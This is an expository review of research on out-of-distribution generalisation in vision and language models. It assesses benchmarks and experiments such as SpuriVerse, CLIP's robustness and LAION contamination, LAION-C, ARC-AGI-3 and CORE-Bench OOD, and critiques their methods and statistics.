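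It is only partly clear what the selected examples have in common. In Terra Incognita, they include half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded examples include centred bobcats in daylight. This is consistent with a shortcut based on daylight, but also with the selected pictures simply being harder to classify. The selected X-rays include a higher share of patients with certain pleural conditions (68%, against 61% in the full set) and also differ in patients' sex and race and in the presence of support devices. AI-generated descriptions of the difference between selected and excluded examples were poor, and one for the PACS sketches was "extreme weather conditions".

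OODSelect gives good evidence that an overall positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can hide subsets of examples where the correlation is consistently negative. Its evidence about why this happens is weaker. Establishing the cause would require an intervention, such as removing the suspected cue from a picture and checking whether the model's answer changes.

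### SpuriVerse

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for vision-language models that includes a version of that intervention. The researchers began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a shortcut might explain, and human annotators accepted 194. In one, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, which may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy.

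For each of the 194 cases, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, keeping the question and correct answer the same. They kept a case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue present, which left 124 types of shortcut. With only ten pictures in each set, some cases would pass by chance. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue would show such a gap in about 13% of cases, and at least one of three such independent models would in about 35%. Since 64% passed, most of the cues probably do have an effect.

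The table gives accuracy for some of the 15 models. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original pictures with shortcut | Generated pictures with shortcut | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |

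Every model did worse than guessing on the original pictures. The selection accounts for part of this, as it did for ImageNet-A. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is almost uninformative, because the benchmark consists of questions it had already got wrong, and the other models may share its weaknesses. The generated pictures are a fairer test, since none was chosen because a model got it wrong. On these, the best model scored about 11 points above guessing and more than 30 points below its own score on ordinary questions. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover the newer systems that have replaced them.

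Yang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 25.0% by asking it only to reason step by step, and to 41.9% by telling it that the picture might contain misleading features and asking it to describe them before answering.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on generated pictures for some types of shortcut and tested them on the types left out. On the original pictures, Llama 3.2 11B's score rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B's from 35.2% to 78.4%. On ordinary questions, however, Llama's score fell from 73.4% to 56.8%, and Qwen's from 81.2% to 67.2%.

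Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to look at the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy elsewhere because they had relied on shortcuts there. Another explanation also fits the results. In every fine-tuning example, the most prominent cue points to the wrong answer, so a model could do well by learning to avoid the obvious answer. This rule, itself a shortcut, would work on new types of shortcut but fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing ordinary questions into the fine-tuning data makes the rule less useful. With that mixture, Qwen scored 64.8% on the original pictures and 74.5% on ordinary questions. It kept much of its improvement, so avoiding the obvious answer is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it was still almost 7 points worse on ordinary questions than before any fine-tuning.

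## Whether test domains are still unseen after training on web data

An out-of-domain test needs a domain that was absent from training. This was fairly easy to arrange when researchers trained on ImageNet, which is almost entirely photographs, so sketches were new to the model. A model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web has probably seen sketches, paintings and embroidery too. Such models score far higher on the old tests, and researchers have argued since 2021 about how much of the improvement is generalisation.

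### Effective robustness

The argument relies on a measure from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Because of accuracy on the line, a high score on a shifted test set may only mean that the classifier is good in general. To correct for this, Taori and colleagues took 78 ordinary ImageNet models and fitted a baseline $\beta$, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with a given standard accuracy. The baseline is a straight line if each accuracy $a$ is plotted as $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats the baseline:

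$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{standard}}(f)\big).$$

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original ImageNet collection, while CLIP models lose about 6. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet should then score about 63% on ImageNet-V2. If it scores 69% instead, its effective robustness is the 6-point difference.

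A model can gain effective robustness by answering some questions at random. Suppose the ordinary model with accuracies of 75% and 63% guesses on half the questions. With 1,000 classes, its accuracies fall to about 37.5% and 31.5%. If the baseline has a slope of one on the transformed scale, it predicts a shifted accuracy of 25.4% for a model with 37.5%, so the guessing model also has an effective robustness of 6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces, which here is −31.5 points. When Fang and colleagues varied the wording of the class descriptions given to CLIP, some wordings raised its effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would have.

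### Why CLIP looked like a break

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on this measure. Of these, 86 used some technique meant to improve robustness, but most of the techniques gave no benefit on natural shifts. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and their gains were small. Among the more accurate models, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. One trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google scored slightly below the baseline.

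Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures and had it classify ImageNet's pictures using the class names but none of ImageNet's labels. They report that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on natural shifts by up to 75%. The table compares two models that use versions of the same network, ResNet-50, with figures from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024).

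| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| ObjectNet | 35.8% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% |

CLIP is 16 points worse on ImageNet but 25 points better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. Its lead is much smaller on ObjectNet, which contains photographs taken from unusual angles.

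Radford and colleagues were more cautious about these results than many who cited them. When they trained a classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, and nearly all the effective robustness disappeared. CLIP also scored only 88% on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than a simple linear classifier on raw pixels. Almost nothing in CLIP's training data resembled those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and that it instead relies on a very varied dataset in the hope that every test will be in-distribution.

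### Tracing the gain to the training data

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the network to match each picture with its caption.

To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with class labels. The two models showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

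In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language but kept a varied set of about 15 million Flickr pictures. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

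Contrastive training on ImageNet's pictures gave little or no effective robustness, and earlier work had shown that randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. This left the training distribution as the explanation. The experiments support it convincingly, but they do not identify which property of the distribution matters. Varied photographs might teach a network features that also work on drawings, or the web data might simply contain drawings.

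### Removing the pictures closest to the test

Web data can spoil a test in two ways. *Sample contamination* means that the training data contain the test pictures or near copies of them. *Domain contamination* means that the training data contain other pictures from the domain that the test treats as unseen, such as different sketches when the test domain is sketches.

Radford and colleagues had looked for sample contamination in 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a dataset's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, went further by also removing pictures that merely resembled the test. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, in a version with about 200 million pictures after removal of duplicates, and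 added ImageNet's training set. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record how similar it is.
2. Remove every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed pictures from the web training data until the remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million pictures, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, 68%, would score about 14% on the sketches, so effective robustness, the margin over that model, fell from about 36 points to about 31. They concluded that close resemblance between training and test pictures could not be the main explanation for the robustness.

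In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to reproduce CLIP's features on in-distribution pictures. On the ImageNet-based tests, the copies closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary models and CLIP. An obvious explanation is that CLIP had seen pictures like the shifted ones and its copies had not. Zhang and colleagues dismissed this by citing the 2023 pruning result, which settled less than they assumed, and attributed the remaining gap to a tendency of networks to learn irrelevant features alongside useful ones.

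But pruning by similarity leaves most of a domain in the training data. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure removes similar sketches of dogs and may keep sketches of cats. The 2023 study noted this and did not claim to measure true out-of-domain performance, which would have required a classifier that could recognise every sketch for removal.

### Removing the drawings and paintings

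Some of the same researchers then built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. They called a picture *natural* if it preserved fine texture, as photographs do, and a *rendition* if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled mixtures and edge cases *ambiguous*.

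They used these labels to train one classifier for natural pictures and another for renditions, and set both thresholds so that 98% of the pictures each one selected from a validation set were correct. At this strict threshold, the classifier for natural pictures found only 41% of the natural pictures, but the aim was to keep the collection pure, even if it was incomplete.

According to the classifiers, the 2023 pruning removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. Before pruning, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures were renditions, or nearly 16 million. In the version pruned against six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the 187 million pictures were renditions, or about 12 million.

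Mayilvahanan and colleagues then assembled LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million natural pictures, and trained CLIP on it from scratch. For comparison, they trained the same model on a random sample of LAION of the same size, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions, and on two mixtures in which renditions replaced some of the natural pictures, 13 million in one and 16 million in the other. They also cleaned the test sets, because several contained pictures from the wrong domain, including photographs in tests of renditions. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned tests of natural pictures and seven of renditions.

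| Training set (57 million pictures each) | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in training, the model lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on natural pictures. The two mixtures are important controls because they differ from LAION-Natural only in replacing natural pictures with renditions, whereas the random sample also includes many ambiguous pictures. On the uncleaned tests the gap was smaller, 22.0% against 40.7%, so stray photographs in those tests had raised the score of the model trained without renditions.

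This is good evidence that much of CLIP's success on drawings and paintings depends on having trained on drawings and paintings. It also makes the explanation that Zhang and colleagues had set aside plausible again. But something did carry over from natural pictures, because random guessing would get around 1% or less on most of these tests, compared with 17.8% here. The more natural pictures a training set contained, the fewer renditions the model also needed to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in saying that web-scale training merely creates an illusion of out-of-domain generalisation.

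The amount of transfer is uncertain because LAION-Natural contains some misclassified pictures. On a separate set of labelled pictures, 95% rather than 98% of the classifier's "natural" selections were correct. An error rate of 2% to 5% would leave 1.1 to 2.9 million misclassified pictures among the 57 million. Many may be borderline cases, but if some are clearly drawings, the true transfer is lower than 17.8%.

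The models in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiments are also small by current standards. They all use one modest architecture, and the largest training set, at 57 million pictures, is a seventh the size of CLIP's in 2021. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural pictures were about 40% as accurate as models trained on a random sample, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million pictures. The researchers expect the ratio to hold at larger scales. That is reasonable but untested, and the experiments don't show whether it would hold for larger networks.

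The experiment leaves two other questions open. The first is whether a model needs drawings of the class in question, which can't be tested by removing every rendition. A model that had seen drawings of cats and photographs of dogs might recognise a drawing of a dog, which would be a real but more limited form of generalisation. The second is what explains CLIP's results on photographs. Renditions can't, because the model trained only on natural pictures had the same effective robustness as ordinary CLIP models on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (a set of photographs selected for being hard). Web photographs may well include the odd angles and backgrounds that make those tests difficult for ImageNet models, but it is hard to train a classifier to find photographs like those in ImageNet-A, because they don't form a recognisable domain.

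### Unknown classes that the model has already seen

In open-set recognition, the supposedly unknown classes can also appear in the training data. In the ImageNet experiment by Vaze and colleagues, a vision transformer detected unknown classes better than its accuracy on known ones would predict. But before fine-tuning it on the 1,000 known classes, its developers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21K, which includes categories from the "unknown" splits.

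This may not fully explain the transformer's advantage, because another network in the comparison, MLP-Mixer, had the same pretraining, and Vaze and colleagues do not report it as an exception to the trend. Still, the result is not evidence that the transformer would detect a class absent from all its training data.

Web-trained models have generally already seen the classes that a test treats as unknown. If CLIP is given the labels "cow" and "camel" and has to reject a horse, it has almost certainly trained on thousands of captioned horses, so it only has to notice that a familiar animal is not on the list. That may be enough for someone who expects only everyday objects as unknowns, but it doesn't show whether the model could reject something it had never seen, such as a new species or a newly designed machine part. Testing that ability would require a training set filtered like LAION-Natural,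 but to remove every picture of the unknown classes and the captions that mention them.

### LAION-C

Instead of cleaning the training data, researchers can look for test pictures that the web doesn't contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C, the standard test with artificial damage, no longer serves its purpose because blur, noise and compression marks are common in web pictures. They replaced it with six stranger distortions:

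- rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of small pictures of similar colour
- shifting strips of it sideways and altering their colours, as in a digital glitch
- redrawing it with bent vertical lines
- covering it with geometric shapes
- covering it with patches from other pictures ("stickers")
- brightening and darkening it in a checkerboard pattern.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. The pictures belong to 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test.

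Heavy distortion might destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on other pictures with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitch | 69.8% | 96.8% |
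| Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Most of the distorted pictures are therefore recognisable in principle. Li and colleagues also tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions the best model was far ahead. This is some of the better evidence that web-trained models can handle an unfamiliar appearance, provided that the distortions really were absent from their training data.

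The evidence on whether test domains are still unseen is mostly indirect. Li and colleagues easily found LAION pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's. They also compared the datasets' average features using FID, a standard distance, and found that LAION-C is farther from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40). But FID compares whole distributions, so a million mosaics like LAION-C's among 400 million web pictures would barely affect it. The experiments with renditions suggest that a small share of in-domain pictures can raise accuracy a great deal.

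Researchers also disagree about how well web training prepares a model for the older corruptions. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP averaged 11.8 points below comparable ImageNet models on artificial shifts and on images altered to fool a classifier, and suspected that its training data lacked such images. Part of that gap arose because CLIP was also less accurate on unaltered ImageNet images. Most of the web-trained models in LAION-C's comparison had the benefit of fine-tuning on ImageNet.

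### OODBench

For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs, including street scenes from driving datasets. They count an object as OOD if it is incidental to the scene or appears in an unusual form. To find such objects automatically, they used two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each picture matched the name of an object in it. A model flagged a picture-name pair as a candidate if the score was low or a different name scored higher. Pairs flagged by both models went into a hard set of about 18,000, and pairs flagged by only one went into an easier set of about 22,000. People then checked samples.

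In the test, a model must determine whether the picture contains the object. Most of the ten models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini, were 20% to 30% less accurate on the hard set than on ordinary pairs. Their main error was missing objects that were there.

A drop like this is almost inevitable, because the selection picked out objects that vision-language models tend to miss. Lin and colleagues offer separate evidence that the pairs are OOD. For open models, they searched the training data for matches to pairs selected by the same rules, and counted the pairs as OOD if at most about 5% had a match. This was true for 49 of 50 models. But a lack of matches rules out only sample contamination. A new photograph of a cow in a pasture would have no match either, though it is clearly in-distribution. A bicycle half hidden at the edge of a street scene may be just as common in the training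 data, but hard to see.

### Whether poor performance can show that data are OOD

The training data of closed models are secret, so Lin and colleagues use the drop in accuracy to decide whether the selected pairs are OOD for these models. They count the pairs as OOD if closed models do worse on them by about as much as open models do. The benchmark's conclusion that models do poorly on OOD data is therefore circular for closed models.

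Li and colleagues use difficulty more carefully, as one of three kinds of evidence, but their reasoning has the same weakness. They argue that if a model solves a test almost perfectly, either it generalises very well or the test is not strictly OOD, and that a harder test is probably more OOD. If difficulty were the only criterion, no model could show that it generalises, because any test it passed would count as in-distribution. For example, the checkerboard pictures, at 88.2% before fine-tuning, look nearly in-distribution by difficulty, but they are about as artificial as the mosaics.

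Low accuracy is evidence that a test domain is unseen only once researchers have ruled out other causes, such as wrong labels, images that lack the information needed to classify them, and test sets made up of images chosen because models get them wrong. In LAION-C, fine-tuning on the same distortions improved accuracy, which rules out missing information as the main cause. The improvement also shows that the model still had a lot to learn about these distortions after its earlier training. It doesn't show that they were absent from the training data, because fine-tuning can also improve accuracy on images that were merely rare.

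Researchers can test whether a model's accuracy depends on having seen a domain by keeping the test fixed and changing the training data. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced 13 million natural pictures with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, while accuracy on natural pictures changed by no more than one percentage point. The test pictures were the same both times, so the difference must have come from the training data. The evidence that renditions were largely absent from the first training set came from a classifier and hand labels, not from the model's score. The method requires access to the training data and the means to retrain, which outsiders lack for closed models such as GPT-4o.

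## Tests of extrapolation for language models

Large language models train on much of the world's public text, and their developers keep the exact contents secret, so outsiders can't filter out a domain as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes this secrecy as a serious obstacle, because researchers can't measure how far a question lies from training data they can't see. Even a newly written question may closely copy an old one.

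Testers therefore use four substitutes. They invent a rule and hold back some of its cases, alter a familiar problem, ask a question with no answer, or set a problem nobody has solved.

### Invented rules

*Length generalisation* means applying a rule to longer inputs than those in training, such as adding ten-digit numbers after training on five-digit ones. *Compositional generalisation* means combining familiar operations in a new way. Zhao and colleagues tested both in an artificial setting, with models trained from scratch, so that they knew exactly what each model's training data contained.

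Each question consists of a string of letters and a list of operations. The two operations are "rotate", which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and "shift", which moves the first letter to the end. To shift CAMEL twice, a model should write AMELC and then MELCA. The intermediate string stands in for a *chain of thought*, the written steps that a language model produces before its answer.

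The models got every question right when the test used the same pairs of operations as training. The table shows the results for new pairs.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
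| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models got the first step right and then went wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models fell back on the most similar pair from training. With CAMEL, that would mean writing AMELC and then rotating it to NZRYP. In the last two rows, the models wrote the wrong step but still reached the right answer, because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. Scoring only the answers in these rows would have shown perfect generalisation.

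The last two rows are weak evidence about reasoning, since a model trained on only one pair can fit its data while ignoring the instructions. The first two are stronger evidence, but a network can still fit the data by memorising three procedures, and training does little to push it towards learning that each one splits into two parts. Ordinary text contains far more combinations, which makes memorising them much harder. The failure was also easy to repair, as the models quickly learned the new kind of example when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them with about 1.5 such examples in every 10,000.

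Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until their working had the length seen in training. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks generalised strongly in arithmetic only when their designers had built the structure of the algorithm into how the networks represent positions. The graph networks described earlier also extrapolated because their designers had supplied the difficult step.

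The paper supports its case with a bound on the expected test loss,

$$R_{\text{test}}\le\hat R_{\text{train}}+2B\,\Delta+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ the number of training examples and $1-\delta$ the confidence level. $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A pair of operations that never occurs in training gives $\Delta=1$, so the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest loss there can be. It therefore says nothing about the cases in the table, and an upper bound could not show that a model must fail anyway.

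The bound is also wrong for trained networks, because its last term is valid only for a predictor chosen before the examples are drawn. For a network that has memorised 10,000 examples and learned nothing else, the formula with $\Delta=0$ and 95% confidence would limit the error on fresh examples to 1.2%.

The experiments are better than the theory, but they don't justify the paper's general conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage outside the training distribution. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and their training data included no ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and found similar trends. Before fine-tuning, these two gave random answers, so they too had to learn the task from a narrow set of examples. Zhao and colleagues accept that their artificial tasks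 may miss much of the variety of natural language.

### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder version of the same problem because the model also has to discover the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation released this collection of 135 small turn-based games in March 2026. A player gets no instructions and must work out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge of the games solved all of them, while every leading model scored below 1%.

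The score measures efficiency as well as success. If a good first-time human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1,\;(h/a)^2\right).$$

On ARC-AGI-3, a model that solved every level with twice as many actions as the human would score only 25%. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model solved almost nothing, although the early models did get stuck. In May, the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. A loose visual resemblance was enough to mislead them, much as a green background misled the cow classifier.

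Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives results under two setups. The foundation's standard setup carries forward only the notes a model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
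| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The two setups give such different scores that people disagree about what the higher one measures. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes it to the harness, the software around the model. But the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It stops the model from losing its own earlier reasoning. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any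 customer can use. With a harness built for the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% is good evidence that it can work out rules it has not seen. It is less clear how unfamiliar those rules were, since newer models came out after the format of the games was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles, but gives no direct evidence of this. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. These results are what one would expect if Opus 5 had practised similar games, although the individual ARC games were still new to it.

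In an older test, ARC-AGI-2, solvers must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. The best system in this year's competition scored 91.25% on private puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. It ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Small size and training from scratch therefore don't by themselves explain the near-total failures Zhao and colleagues observed.

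### Altered versions of familiar problems

A tester can change a problem that models already solve instead of inventing a new rule. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) made this approach well known by turning school word problems into templates and filling them with new names and numbers. Some versions also added an irrelevant remark. A model that has learned the arithmetic should do equally well on every version, but the models of 2024 did not. Zhao and colleagues cite the work as evidence that irrelevant phrases can lower accuracy substantially.

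Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, made larger changes. They studied models that had improved through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries problems and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. Their first experiment shows why they wanted a different kind of test. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and another on its test problems. Both scored 74.0% on the test problems, up from 68.8% before training. With ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, the model trained on the training problems scored 42.0%, and the one trained on the test problems scored 64.2%.

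Chen and colleagues conclude that testing a model on unseen problems no longer adequately measures generalisation. A simpler explanation of their result is that reinforcement learning improved the model by only five points and apparently led to little memorising, so seeing the test problems brought no benefit. A model that generalises perfectly to new problems of the same kind would also score the same whether or not it had seen the test problems. The experiment provides little evidence about problems of a different kind, which needed a separate test.

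For that test, they trained models on 2,000 problems from one cluster of similar questions and sorted the remaining problems by their distance from that cluster. The table shows the change in accuracy due to training, in percentage points.

| Model | Nearest problems | 2nd group | 3rd group | 4th group | Farthest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
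| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both rows is convincing. The claim that training made performance worse on the farthest group is less convincing, because each group has only 80 problems and a loss of 2.5 points is just two problems. If training changed one answer in ten from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, more than the loss itself.

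One counterfactual test replaces a rule of mathematics with a false one that the model must follow. For example, $8-2\times3$ is normally 2, but it is 18 if subtraction comes before multiplication. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on a balanced set of ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. A smaller model's score fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one case, a model used the standard order of operations instead of the new one.

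These results don't prove Chen and colleagues' claim that the models recite and do not reason. An answer counted as correct only if it applied the false rule, and the larger model did this in about two cases out of five. A model that only recited would have scored close to zero. Some of the drop may have come from flawed questions, since reviewers judged about 5% to 7% of a sample unsolvable or ambiguous. The main comparison also leaves out the original models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made them better or worse at following unfamiliar rules.

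### New disciplines

Moving to another field of work is a larger change than altering one calculation. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested this with CORE-Bench, in which an AI agent has to reproduce the results of a published study from its code and data. The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The best agents get nearly all of them right, but this might mean only that developers had tuned their agents to the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues therefore built CORE-Bench OOD, with ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science.

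They ran 12 agents on both sets, all based on OpenAI models in the Codex program.

| Agent | CORE-Bench v1.1 | CORE-Bench OOD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 97.4% | 100% |
| Average of all 12 | 94.0% | 90.8% |

High scores therefore carried over to new disciplines, falling by about three points on average. But with 19 tasks, each task is worth 5.3 points. Based on the paper's 95% confidence interval, even an agent that solved all 19 could have a true success rate as low as 83%.

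The selection of tasks may also have raised the agents' scores slightly. In the last round of checks, Nadgir and colleagues looked for errors only in tasks that the agents had failed, and removed five. Removing broken tasks is reasonable, but this check would have missed any that agents passed by luck.

"OOD" here means outside the distribution of the original benchmark. The result is good evidence that the agents had not merely adapted to CORE-Bench's three fields. But the models' training data presumably included a lot of physics and engineering code, so the result is much weaker evidence of how the agents would perform in a discipline missing from their training.

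### Consistency on easy questions

A model may solve a problem once and fail on a slightly different version, or even on the same problem the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 easy questions, grouped into 136 families of four related questions. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

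On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On average, they answered every question in a family correctly on every try for 85.8% of families. A typical top model therefore made at least one mistake in about 19 families. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

Some of the fall from 97% to 86% is inevitable, because one mistake fails the whole family. If a model has to answer four questions correctly on four tries each, it must give 16 correct answers. If it made independent errors at a rate of 3%, it would pass only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of families. A score of 86% would then mean that the errors cluster in relatively few families and that the model answers most of the exam reliably.

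The consistency score also mixes two kinds of failure. A model that always gets one version of a question right and another version wrong has probably failed to learn the general rule. If its answers to the same version are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, a change of distribution can't be the cause, since the input hasn't changed. This second kind of failure matters to anyone who relies on the model, but it isn't evidence about extrapolation.

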